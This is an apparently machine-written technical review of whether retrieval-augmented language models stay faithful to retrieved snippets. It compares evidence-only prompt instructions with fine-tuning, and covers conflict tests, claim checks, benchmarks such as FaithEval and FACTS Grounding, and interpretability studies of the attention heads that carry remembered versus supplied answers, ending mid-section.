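# Whether language models stay faithful to retrieved evidence: instruction prompts and task-specific fine-tuning compared

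## How a retrieval-augmented answer is made, and what it means for it to be faithful

Retrieval-augmented generation lets a language model answer from documents it was not trained on. A search component finds passages relevant to the user's question, software adds them to the model's prompt, and the model writes its answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name and the basic design. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), it has since become the default way to connect a model to knowledge it lacks, such as a client's files, a product catalogue or yesterday's news.

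Training stores many facts in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and the model can recall them without any retrieved text. These stored facts are called its parametric memory ("parameters" is another word for weights). An answer can draw on the retrieved text, parametric memory or both, and a reader usually cannot tell which.

An invented case makes this concrete. A shop runs an assistant on its website, and a customer asks how long they have to return a kettle. Many shops allow 30 days, so a model with no documents would answer 30. For this question the search component finds two snippets, a snippet being a piece of retrieved text that goes into the prompt as evidence:

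> Snippet A, current returns policy: "You may return goods within 14 days of delivery. Goods must be unused."
>
> Snippet B, phone department: "You may return a phone within 21 days of delivery."

The right answer is 14 days. Snippet B is a distractor because it looks relevant but does not answer the question. The answer in Snippet A differs from the one in parametric memory, which makes this a knowledge conflict.

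### From question to answer

The work starts before any customer asks anything. Software cuts the document collection into short chunks, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Lewis and colleagues cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. When a question x arrives, the system encodes it as a vector too, and the retriever scores each chunk d by the dot product of the two:

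score(x, d) = φ_q(x) · φ_d(d)

Here φ_q encodes questions and φ_d encodes documents. The retriever keeps the k best chunks (5 or 10 during training in the 2020 system). Other retrievers match words instead of vectors, or combine the two.

A high score means that a chunk resembles the question, but the chunk may not answer it, which is how the phone page gets in, and it may be out of date. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) reports a test of six embedding models on pairs of facts, one current and one stale. The models ranked the current fact higher in only 45.7 to 55.7% of pairs, which is close to chance. The test used the stored memories of AI agents rather than shop policies, but if last year's returns page is still in the collection, there is little reason to expect the retriever to rank this year's higher.

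*Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (Sunil, V and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard procedure as a short algorithm: encode the question, retrieve the top k documents, join them to the question, and generate. Joining everything into one prompt is the usual choice because it requires no change to the model. The original system instead ran the generator with each document separately and averaged the resulting probabilities, giving more weight to documents with higher retrieval scores.

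The model then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token has a probability of the form

p_θ(y_i | x, z, y_1, …, y_{i−1})

where x is the question with any instructions, z the retrieved text, y_1 to y_{i−1} the answer so far, and θ the model's weights. Parametric memory enters here, through θ. Every token depends on the snippets and on the weights together, and no term in the expression switches the remembered facts off. Nor could one simply remove θ, since the same weights hold the model's ability to read the snippets in the first place.

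Lewis and colleagues observed this mixing when their system wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway. One retrieved document dominated as the system began the title *The Sun Also Rises*, but no single document did after the title's first token. The generator alone could complete the title from memory when given "The Sun". So a model may draw the start of a phrase from a document and complete it from its weights.

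The model's memory can also affect earlier steps. Tang and colleagues describe systems that ask the model whether it knows the answer and retrieve only if it does not, although models are poor judges of the limits of their own knowledge. In the shop example, such a system might skip the search and answer "30 days" with no snippet in the prompt. Other systems have the model draft a hypothetical answer and search with that, so a remembered "30 days" could steer the search toward the wrong page. In agentic systems, the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop, so memory can affect the process at more points.

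### Faithful and true are different properties

An answer is faithful if the supplied snippets support every claim in it, whether or not the snippets are true. Thulke, Kemmler and colleagues (2025), in *Listen to the Context*, require that a response neither contradict the retrieved passages nor add anything absent from them. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, split an answer into separate claims and label each one entailed, contradicted or baseless. They count the whole answer as unfaithful if any claim is contradicted or baseless.

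A source can support an answer that uses different words. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) accept paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the source in their study of machine-written summaries, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. For example, if the kettle arrived on 10 March, "you can return it until 24 March" is faithful to snippet A.

Truth is a separate matter, so there are four combinations. In the table, the shop's real policy is 14 days.

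| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | "14 days", from the current policy | "45 days", from an old policy page that the shop forgot to delete |
| Unfaithful | "14 days, and we refund the card you paid with", where the shop does this but no snippet mentions it | "30 days", from memory, with snippet A in the prompt |

Answers that are true but unfaithful are common enough to distort a test. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the system of Lewis and colleagues still answered 11.8% of questions correctly when no retrieved document contained the answer. Some of those answers may have come from clues in the documents, but many probably came from the model's memory. Thulke and colleagues found a larger gap in ClimateGPT, a model specialised for climate science. The snippets in its prompt supported 30% of its claims, while the whole document collection supported 61%, so by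 this measure close to a third of its claims had support in the collection but not in the text the model was given.

Researchers disagree about whether an answer may include true information that isn't in the source. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions in a summary, as when one model correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016 although the article gave no year. But over 90% of the additions from outside the source in their data were wrong, which is some reason for caution. Yu and colleagues rule out all additions, because terms of service vary between plans and change over time, and because an auditor can then check an answer by reading the retrieved documents alone. The strict view seems clearly right for a returns policy, because the shop's document determines the answer and general knowledge about shops is of very little use.

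Staying faithful to the documents is less clearly right when they may be wrong. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) sorts questions by whether the model's answer from memory is correct and whether its answer from the retrieved text is correct. Following the text helps when only the text leads to the right answer, but turns a right answer into a wrong one when only memory is correct. When both are wrong, the only good outcome is for the model to abstain (decline to answer).

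Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use a stricter definition of faithfulness in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call a citation faithful only if the cited document both supports the statement and helped to cause it. A model can state from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite a document that happens to agree. That answer is faithful in the ordinary sense, which requires only support, but not in the stricter one. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were added after the fact in this way. Similarly, if the model had learned the 14-day figure for the kettle in training, its answer would look the same whether or not it had used snippet A. Researchers who want to know which source a model relies on therefore often construct knowledge conflicts, where the model's training and the retrieved text lead to different answers.

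### Four ways to be unfaithful

A model may answer from memory instead of the evidence, as when Snippet A is in the prompt and the assistant still answers "30 days". Yu and colleagues give a small, real example in which a source names a plaintiff as "Joe Doe" and the model writes the far more familiar "John Doe".

The model can also add details that the retrieved text doesn't support. In the answer "You have 14 days from delivery, and return postage is free", the period is correct, but the free postage appears nowhere in the retrieved text. These additions are easy to miss because the rest of the answer is supported.

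In misreading, the model uses the snippets but gets them wrong. The assistant might apply the phone rule to the kettle and answer "21 days", or count the 14 days from purchase instead of delivery. *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of model answers with their unfaithful passages marked, separates evident conflicts, such as a wrong number or a misspelled name, from subtle ones, where a term with different implications changes the meaning. Yu and colleagues found a model that wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew" when its source reported 100 people ill (95 passengers and 5 crew).

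Finally, the model may answer when the snippets do not contain the answer. Suppose the retriever misses snippet A and returns only the phone page. The assistant should reply that it cannot find a returns period for kettles, but it may instead answer "30 days" from memory, or apply the phone rule to kettles and answer "21 days". *CLADE* (2026) studies cases in between, where the evidence narrows down the answer without settling it. If the phone page added that all other goods have a shorter period, the assistant could faithfully reply "less than 21 days" but not "14 days".

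How often each failure occurs depends on the system. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the best breakdown from real use, based on a Korean financial chatbot. Human assessors flagged 960 of the chatbot's 2,265 answers for errors of all kinds. Experts inspected 434 of these and confirmed 224 as hallucinations, the usual term for content without support. Of the 224, 37% added unsupported information, 29% answered without the needed evidence, and 20% contradicted the supplied text. Most of the rest missed the point of the question, and 5% were refusals to answalthough the evidence was there.

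Those categories do not separate replacement from misreading, and the two are hard to tell apart from the output alone because a wrong number looks the same whether it came from memory or from a misread snippet. In the shop example, "30" points to memory only because no snippet contains it. When Yu and colleagues rechecked the RAGTruth answers, they found 3,540 unfaithful passages that the original annotators had missed. They attributed 8% of these to interference from prior knowledge and 39% to unsupported generalisation. These shares may not hold for unfaithful text in general, since the passages had already escaped one round of checking. But they are consistent with Augenstein (2025), who cautions in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that knowledge conflicts are rare in real retrieved text and that artificial tests overstate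 their effect. A remedy that only stops memory from overriding the snippets may therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

### Changing the prompt or changing the weights

The simplest remedy is an evidence-only instruction, a line in the prompt such as "Answer only from the snippets below, and if they do not contain the answer, reply that you cannot find it." In the formula above, this changes x but not θ. The shop can add or remove the line in a minute, with any model that accepts a prompt. How well the instruction works depends on how well the model already follows instructions. That skill comes largely from instruction tuning, the general training on many kinds of requests and good responses that turns a raw model into an assistant.

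The other remedy is to change θ. Task-specific fine-tuning continues the model's training on examples of the one task it will perform, here answering customers from snippets. Tang and colleagues note that fine-tuning in general needs access to the weights, takes more computation as the amount of data grows, and can damage abilities the model already had. The aim here is to teach the model to use the snippets, not to memorise particular answers. If every training example had 14 days as its answer, the model could memorise the number and keep repeating it after the shop changed its policy. Useful examples therefore vary the policies, so that the model can answer reliably only by using the snippets. They may also include distractors, as in RAFT, which trains a model to pick out the supporting passages from among irrelevant ones.

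Three kinds of training appear in this work:

- Supervised fine-tuning shows the model prompts paired with good answers and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. For the kettle, the pair would be the question with both snippets and the answer "14 days from delivery".
- Preference training uses two answers to the same prompt, one better than the other, and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Here "14 days" would be the preferred answer and "30 days" the rejected one.
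- Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers, scores them with a reward, and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward might be one point when the snippets support every claim. Search-R1, an agentic system, learned in this way when to search, with a reward based on its final answer.

Thulke and colleagues tested instruction prompts and fine-tuning on the same climate questions. Llama 2 Chat, a general assistant, was instructed to rely solely on the references, and they supported 48% of its claims. For ClimateGPT, built on the same underlying model but fine-tuned on climate material, the figure was only 30%. Many of the answers in its training data contained claims that the accompanying passages did not support, and retraining it without the worst of that data raised the figure to 57%. The newer Llama 3.1, with the instruction and no climate training, reached 67%.

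## How faithfulness is tested, and why the tests disagree

Researchers test faithfulness in two main ways. In a conflict test, they edit a document so that it supports a different answer and see whether the model's answer changes too. In a claim check, they leave the document unchanged, split the model's answer into separate claims, and compare each one with the text. For the shop assistant, a conflict test would change Snippet A to allow 45 days and see whether the assistant then answers 45. A claim check would compare each part of the assistant's normal answer with the original policy.

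### What the two tests measure

A conflict test gives a context-following rate:

context-following rate = conflicts in which the model gives the snippet's answer / all conflicts

Suppose a researcher edits 200 documents. The model gives the edited document's answer 120 times, the answer from its training data 40 times, and something else 40 times. Its context-following rate is 120/200, or 60%.

Many papers report a memorisation ratio instead, as Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) did in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*:

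M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of answers that match the original (remembered) answer, and p_s is the share that match the substitute in the edited document. In the example the ratio is 40/(40 + 120), or 25%. The ratio leaves out the 40 answers that matched neither source, so subtracting it from 100% gives 75%, which overstates the true context-following rate of 60%.

Both measures depend on the model having remembered an answer. If it has never come across a film's director, it will probably take whatever name the document offers, which looks the same as giving up a firm memory. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) raises this problem for the lowest memorisation ratios. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found a clear case in several small models, which hardly ever gave a remembered answer about who wrote a book but could not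 name any of the authors without a document.

A claim check gives a supported-claim share:

supported-claim share = claims that the snippets support / all claims in the answer

The answer "You have 14 days from delivery, the kettle must be unused, return postage is free, and the refund takes five days" contains four claims. Snippet A supports the first two and contains nothing about the others, so the share of supported claims is 2/4, or 50%. In some benchmarks, such as the one by Yu and colleagues, an answer passes only if the source supports every claim. This makes a large difference for long answers. If a model writes ten claims per answer, 95% of its claims are supported, and errors are independent, only about 60% of its answers pass (0.95 to the tenth power).

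A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. A conflict test that checks only for the number counts "14 days, and return postage is free" as a full success, even though the snippet doesn't support the claim about postage. A claim check would catch that, but it can't detect when a model answers from memory and the answer happens to match the snippet.

### The 47% and the 96%

The best-known disagreement is between two conflict tests. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) describes it as a gap of 49 percentage points. By that paper's account, models ignored the document about 47% of the time in the work of Longpre and colleagues, but followed it about 96% of the time in a later study by Xie and colleagues. Neither number appears as an overall result in the text or tables of the original papers, although their findings do differ.

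Longpre and colleagues mainly tested T5, which they had fine-tuned to answer Natural Questions from one retrieved passage. They chose questions whose answer was a name, date, number, organisation or place, and used software to replace every mention of that answer in the supporting passage with another of the same type. One edited passage said that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answered "Germany". They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly with the unedited passage.

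The memorisation ratio depended heavily on what the model had seen in fine-tuning. It was 29.5% on the training questions, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not. On a separate set of news questions it was 9.3%. A second model, fine-tuned on news questions, gave the original answer up to 75% of the time. The ratio also rose with model size. On the questions with familiar answers, it went from under 15% in the smallest model (60 million parameters) to 50% or more in the larger ones (up to 11 billion). The closest figure to 47% in the text or tables is 47.5%, but that is the share of invented answers in a sample of 40 answers that matched neither the original nor the substitute. A fairer summary would be that models ignored the document anywhere from almost never to 75% of the time, depending on the model and the questions.

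These models had already received task-specific fine-tuning, and much of the memory that interfered seems to have come from it. Training on less relevant passages taught the model to ignore the passage more often. Adding edited passages to the training data lowered the ratio to 2.6% or less on all four sets of questions, and raised accuracy on unedited questions by 7 points for unfamiliar answers and 4 points for news. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA for a model trained with many passages per question instead of one.

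Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, argued that swapping names in a passage makes poor evidence. In one of their examples, London replaces Washington, D.C., but is still described as the capital of the USA and home of the Washington Monument, so the context points to the original name. They instead asked a model for its answer and its reasons, then had ChatGPT write a fluent passage from scratch supporting a different answer. They dropped questions that the model answered inconsistently. The model then chose between its remembered answer, the passage's answer and "uncertain".

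They tested eight models on PopQA, which has questions about people, films, places and similar subjects, and on StrategyQA, which has true-or-false questions. When ChatGPT was given two contradicting passages and no others, its memorisation ratio on PopQA was 3.7%, which is probably where the 96% comes from. Across the eight models, the ratio ranged from 1.7 to 15.8% on PopQA and from 2.6 to 44.9% on StrategyQA, so 96% is not typical of every model or task.

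The case for fluency as the explanation is fairly strong, because when Xie and colleagues tried name-swapping on the same models, the models tended to keep their remembered answers even though the prompt told them to answer from the evidence. Fouilhé and colleagues compared a single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens making the same false claim. The passage raised the probability of the document's answer in all 31 models, by a median of 19 percentage points.

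The wording of the question matters as well as fluency. In one of the 31 models, switching between a plain question and an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of…" changed the share of remembered answers by up to 95 points. A context-following rate measured with a single prompt format is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves in general.

Faithfulness to a passage also depends on what other passages are in the prompt. When Xie and colleagues added a passage supporting the model's remembered answer to one contradicting it, ChatGPT's memorisation ratio on PopQA rose from 3.7 to 43.0%, and that of Llama 2 7B, a small open model, rose from 2.6 to 58.4%. GPT-4's ratio reached about 80% on the most popular subjects. The order of the passages made little difference to GPT-4, but the ratio for PaLM 2, a Google model, rose from 38.6 to 72.2% when the contradicting passage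 came first instead of second. Retrieval often returns a mixture of passages, so a test with one document may make a system look more faithful than it is in use.

### Five models and one contradicting sentence

Jeripity Venkata suggests that earlier results clash because researchers have compared three different situations. When the model is given only one document, the quality of that document matters most. When the model's own answer is also in the conversation, how well the model has learned the fact matters too. When the prompt specifies which source to use, that instruction can override both factors. The experiments cover all three situations with five models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek.

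The study used 450 PopQA questions in three equal groups, sorted by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page each month. For each question, software picked a wrong answer of the right kind and put it into one flat sentence, such as "The director of [film] is [wrong name]." The models answered under four conditions:

- The question alone, to find out what the model remembers.
- The contradicting sentence followed by the question.
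- The same, after a reminder in the prompt of what the model had answered before.
- A conversation in which the model's own answer stands as its earlier turn, and the user then says that a new source disagrees.

This took 8,970 calls to the models. Another 1,000 calls tested two opposite instructions on 100 of the questions. One was to use only the document and no prior knowledge, and the other was to use the model's own knowledge, with a warning that the document might contain errors. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the contradicting sentence.

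| Model | Sentence alone | After a reminder | After its own earlier answer | "Only the document" | "Your own knowledge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 97.1 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 80.2 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |

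When given only the sentence, four of the five models followed it at least 96% of the time. All the models except Gemini, which hardly changed, followed it less often once they had committed to an answer. DeepSeek's rate fell to 53.4%, partly because of hedging, since about a quarter of its answers in that condition matched neither name.

Well-known facts were harder to override. After committing to an answer, Claude switched to the sentence's answer in 95.3% of cases for the least-viewed subjects and 71.7% for the most-viewed. The corresponding rates were 94.6% and 71.0% for GPT-5.5, and 84.6% and 53.8% for Llama. (The paper's discussion gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts, but its results show that this is the rate for obscure ones.) A statistical analysis showed the same pattern in all five language models, although Gemini's was weak and disappeared under some ways of counting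 hedged answers.

Jeripity Venkata also checked whether facts on frequently edited Wikidata pages were easier to override, since frequent edits might mean that the training data contained several versions of a fact. Edit counts had no effect once the analysis took page views into account. But PopQA's questions are mostly about stable facts, such as a film's director, so this result may not hold for facts that change, such as a shop's returns policy.

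Llama was the only model that often didn't follow the sentence when the conversation contained no earlier answer. For the best-known subjects, it followed the sentence only 72.0% of the time. It mostly departed from the sentence on questions it had answered correctly by itself, but some of the wrong answers it was given were absurd. One sentence named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of Rand Paul, a living US senator. An answer that rejects this claim is unfaithful to the document but hard to call bad.

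The choice of instruction made the largest difference in the study. Every model followed the document when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini mostly ignored the same document, while Llama and DeepSeek still followed it more than half the time. These rates appear to exclude answers that matched neither name. The breakdown by popularity counts every answer, and it implies that under "your own knowledge" Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the document about 5% of the time, Gemini about 6%, Llama about 41% and DeepSeek about 63%. By the same count, the rate under "only the document" was at least 91% in every group.

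This result mostly shows the effect of the opposite instruction rather than the evidence-only one. Four of the models already followed the document 96 to 99% of the time with no instruction, so the evidence-only instruction could barely improve them. The exception is Llama, which followed the document on well-known subjects 72.0% of the time with no instruction and at least 91% with it. This suggests that the instruction does help models that don't already follow the document closely, but the second figure comes from only 33 questions, so the evidence is quite weak.

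The study has other limits. Each "document" was one sentence, with no surrounding text, distractors or competing snippets. The scoring matched strings of at least six characters, so it could miss a short surname. Without any document, the models answered only 40 to 62% of the questions correctly, so in many of the conflicts the sentence may have contradicted little more than a guess. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap between the two older studies to the coherence of their passages, but these experiments never varied coherence.

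### How the task changes the result

How much a conflict harms a model's performance depends on the task. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested GPT-5.2 and five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using the same conflicts in five tasks: copying a sentence from the passage, answering only from the passage, answering only from memory, combining passage and memory, and answering from two passages that disagree.

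For each model, they first looked for questions to which it gave the same answer across several phrasings and rejected the alternative. They then gave it a passage that agreed with this answer, a plausible passage that contradicted it, or an implausible one. The plausible passages came from existing datasets of questions with more than one defensible answer. GPT-4o wrote the implausible ones, for instance by moving the US Navy's first use of the Whitehead torpedo from the 1890s to 1752.

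Conflict between the passage and the model's memory did little harm when the model only had to copy a sentence, but accuracy fell in every model when it had to answer from the passage alone. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with passages that implausibly contradicted its memory than with passages that agreed with it, even though the prompt told it to use only the passage. Its accuracy also fell when it had to ignore the passage and answer from memory, from 89.2% with an agreeing passage to 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one.

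This is much worse than the result in the *Three Regimes* study, where GPT-5.5 followed both instructions almost perfectly. GPT-5.5 is a newer model, but the tests also differ. Sun and colleagues used passages instead of single sentences, kept only questions the model already answered consistently, and asked for an explanation before the model chose from four options. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear which matter. An instruction that works almost perfectly on one-sentence trivia may still fail when the passages are longer and the model's prior answers are more consistent.

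Making the instruction more forceful did not reliably help. Sun and colleagues tried three strengths on two small models, from "Try to answer based on…" to "You MUST strictly and exclusively use…". Average accuracy across the tasks rose from 45.7 to 49.5% in Mistral 7B but fell from 45.2 to 30.8% in OLMo 2 7B. When Mistral had to answer from the passage alone, it did better with plausible contradictions than with agreeing passages. This reverses the main result, although the researchers say that the pattern across passage types stayed the same throughout. Repeating the passage several times was more effective at making models follow it, and worked about as well as adding an explanation of why the passage was right.

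The same study found that a language model's own knowledge can affect how it grades answers, which is a problem for claim checks because language models often do the grading. On 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less than the humans agreed with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). In one case, the passage said that people can treat most toothache at home, and recommended sandpaper and motor oil. The expected answer was simply "yes". A model repeated the passage faithfully, and GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous.

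Fifty examples are too few to estimate how often this happens. But the bias would matter most when the document and general knowledge disagree, and those are the cases faithfulness tests are meant to catch. A grader might also make the opposite mistake and pass a claim because it is true, without noticing that the document never makes it.

### Longer documents and missing answers

FaithEval is a conflict test with longer contexts and some other kinds of bad evidence. Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025), in *FaithEval*, built about 4,900 problems of three kinds:

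- In 2,400, a language model had removed the evidence for the answer, and the right response was "unknown".
- In 1,500, two passages gave different answers, and the right response was "conflict".
- In 1,000, several paragraphs of invented evidence supported a false answer to a school science question, such as that a branch floats because wood is magnetic. The right response was the false answer.

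The test covered 18 models available in September 2024. Every prompt included an instruction to use only the information in the context, and the prompts for the first two kinds of problem also specified when to reply "unknown" or "conflict".

The best-known result comes from the science questions. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of them correctly with no context. When given coherent but invented evidence and instructed to use only that evidence, it gave the answer the evidence supported just 47.5% of the time. People given a sample of the same problems did so 95% of the time.

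One likely reason is that models have learned school science firmly. Xie and colleagues looked at 50 cases in which models did not follow fluent passages, and found that many involved common sense that was hard to override. What a model has learned about a little-known film is much easier to override. Still, every prompt in FaithEval included the instruction, so the benchmark cannot measure how much worse the models would have done without it.

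A low score on these problems is also not always bad. In a physics lesson, a model that refuses to say that wood is magnetic is arguably more useful than one that agrees. A model cannot use general knowledge to correct a shop's returns policy in this way, so results from false science may exaggerate how hard it would be for a shop to keep a model faithful to its documents. The results still suggest a risk for anyone whose documents contain surprising claims.

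Every model's accuracy fell when the answer was removed from the passages, by 13.6 to 68.4 points. Phi-3 medium, a Microsoft model, scored 75.8% on the original passages, not far below the best model, but only 7.4% when it should have replied "unknown". The models differed more on conflicting passages, where OpenAI's GPT-4 models averaged about 89% and the Phi-3 models about 6%.

When Ming and colleagues added the instruction about conflicts to prompts whose passages did not conflict, average accuracy fell from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped with both missing and conflicting evidence, but even then the best model recognised missing evidence only 71.8% of the time.

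### Scoring whole answers

In most conflict tests, the model answers with a name or one option from a list, but real assistants write paragraphs. In *Lost-In-The-Later*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a longer answer comes from the supplied text and how much from memory, using questions in English, Spanish and Danish. Only about 50 to 76% of the output was based on the text, even when the text agreed with the models' memory. The share fell further, but not drastically, when the text was counterfactual.

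Conflicts are only part of the problem. The models also tended to neglect information late in the text, so a snippet's position in the prompt may affect whether the answer uses it. Prompts designed to encourage use of the text improved grounding by 12% on average.

Tao and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made models use the text less, which seems to contradict FaithEval's results. Both findings can be true. Reasoning may help a model notice that an answer is missing or that two passages disagree, which FaithEval tests. But it also made open-ended answers shorter, and they covered less of the text. Whether reasoning improves faithfulness therefore depends partly on the test.

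The best-known leaderboard for whole answers is Google's FACTS Grounding. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review, reports that it has 1,719 examples in fields such as medicine, law, finance and retail. Each pairs a document of up to 32,000 tokens with a request that needs a long answer. According to *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), judge models first disqualify responses that don't do what the user asked, then pass each remaining response only if the document supports all of it. Google DeepMind (2024) used three judges from different companies (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and averaged their scores.

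The early leader, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 83.6%. A year later, the best score in the table below was 74.2%, from the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) explains that version 2 kept the same prompts but changed the judge models, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. The lower score therefore doesn't show that models became less faithful, since stricter judges could lower scores even as models improve.

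The table shows version 2 scores from December 2025 for the eight models with the highest overall scores on the wider FACTS suite. Their makers have since released newer models, so the table does not show how the best models of late 2026 perform. The last column comes from a separate part of the suite, which tests what a model knows without documents.

| Model | Grounding (%) | Knowledge from memory (%) |
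|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 51.5 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |

Higher knowledge scores did not go with greater faithfulness in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on knowledge but 5 points lower on grounding, a difference larger than the margin of error of about 2 points on each score. OpenAI's o3 scored nearly twice as high as Gemini 2.5 Flash on knowledge but about half as high on grounding. A buyer who picks the model with the best general knowledge may therefore get one that adds more of its own material to the shop's policy.

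FACTS Grounding can fail a long response for one unsupported claim, so its scores do not mean that a quarter or more of what these models write lacks support. If a typical response had ten claims and errors were independent, a model scoring 74% would have support for about 97% of its claims. That is well above the 50 to 76% that Tao and colleagues measured, but their questions let models add what they knew, while FACTS Grounding requires an answer based entirely on the document.

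## What happens inside the model when a snippet contradicts its memory

Faithfulness tests record which answer a model gives, but not how it got there. To find out, researchers change one part of the network while the model processes a snippet that contradicts its memory, and see whether the answer changes. This requires access to the weights, so almost all the evidence comes from open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. These are probably far smaller than the commercial models behind most assistants.

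### The parts of the network

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Each layer has two kinds of parts. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, so a snippet's content can reach the answer only through them. Feed-forward layers work on one token at a time, and many researchers regard them as the main place where a model stores facts. For token i, the stream after layer ℓ is

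x_i^ℓ = x_i^(ℓ−1) + a_i^ℓ + m_i^ℓ

where a is what the attention heads add and m is what the feed-forward layer adds. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's stream into probabilities for the next token. Because the contributions add up, the stream can hold support for two answers at once, such as "30" from memory and "14" from Snippet A, and later layers can still strengthen either one.

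### One conflict from start to finish

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied conflicts between a prompt and a model's memory in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 1,200 attention heads. They took questions about capital cities that the model could answer from memory and put a false sentence before each one, as in "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" They then switched off parts of the network, or stopped the last token from attending to particular words, and measured how the probability of the answer changed.

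Researchers found three stages in how a model processes a prompt that falsely gives Rome as the capital of France. First, early feed-forward layers add information about the words in the prompt, including what the model has learned about France. Attention heads then carry the question to the last token, first the relation ("capital of") and then the subject ("France"). In the middle to late layers, other heads bring in both answers, "Rome" from the false sentence and "Paris" from the word "France", where the earlier layers have placed what the model remembers. The conflict arises only at this last stage, when both answers enter the same residual stream.

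The remembered answer also reaches the end of the prompt through attention. Jin and colleagues call the attention heads that carry it "memory heads" and the heads that copy the snippet's answer "context heads". When they added a second sentence giving the correct capital, GPT-2 XL gave that capital 97.6% of the time, but it copied the name from the new sentence instead of recalling it. The same correct answer can therefore come from memory or the prompt. This matters for the stricter definition of faithfulness, which requires the document to have helped produce the answer.

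The timing seems similar in newer models. Fouilhé and colleagues estimated at each layer which of the two answers was more probable. In all the model families they tested, one answer became clearly more probable than the other only in the second half of the network.

If these heads determine the choice, removing selected ones should change which source the model uses. Jin and colleagues tested this on eight models. Removing heads that reduced use of the snippet raised the snippet's share of answers from 50.3% to 88.8% on average, and removing heads that reduced use of memory raised memory's share from 49.7% to 93.7%.

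The researchers also compared removing attention heads with giving a written instruction. For a single false sentence, the two methods worked about equally well in Llama 2 7B. The model followed the sentence 53.7% of the time with neither method, 96.6% with the instruction and 97.4% with the heads removed. When GPT-3.5 rewrote the sentence as a longer document, the model followed it only 4.0% of the time with neither method. This is unusual, since models are generally more likely to follow longer passages. The instruction didn't help (2.2%), but removing heads raised the rate to 73.4%, and using both methods raised it to 85.3%.

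The model could therefore take its answer from the document, but the instruction did not make it do so. This is a fairly weak test of instructions, because these models had not been instruction-tuned. Removing heads may also damage other abilities, but the researchers did not test for this.

### A single direction that sets the source

These experiments show where the two answers enter the stream, but not what settles the choice between them. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for that, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They built a task from pairs of prompts with the same text and question but opposite instructions. In simplified form, both prompts in one pair state that London is the capital of France and then ask for the capital:

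- One prompt tells the model to listen only to the context, so the right answer is London.
- The other tells it to ignore the context, so the right answer is Paris.

In the main dataset, the false claim came in a paragraph that a language model had written about a subject from Wikipedia. The researchers scored models by pair accuracy, which counts a pair only if both answers are right:

pair accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[answer under "only listen" = snippet's answer] × 1[answer under "ignore" = remembered answer]

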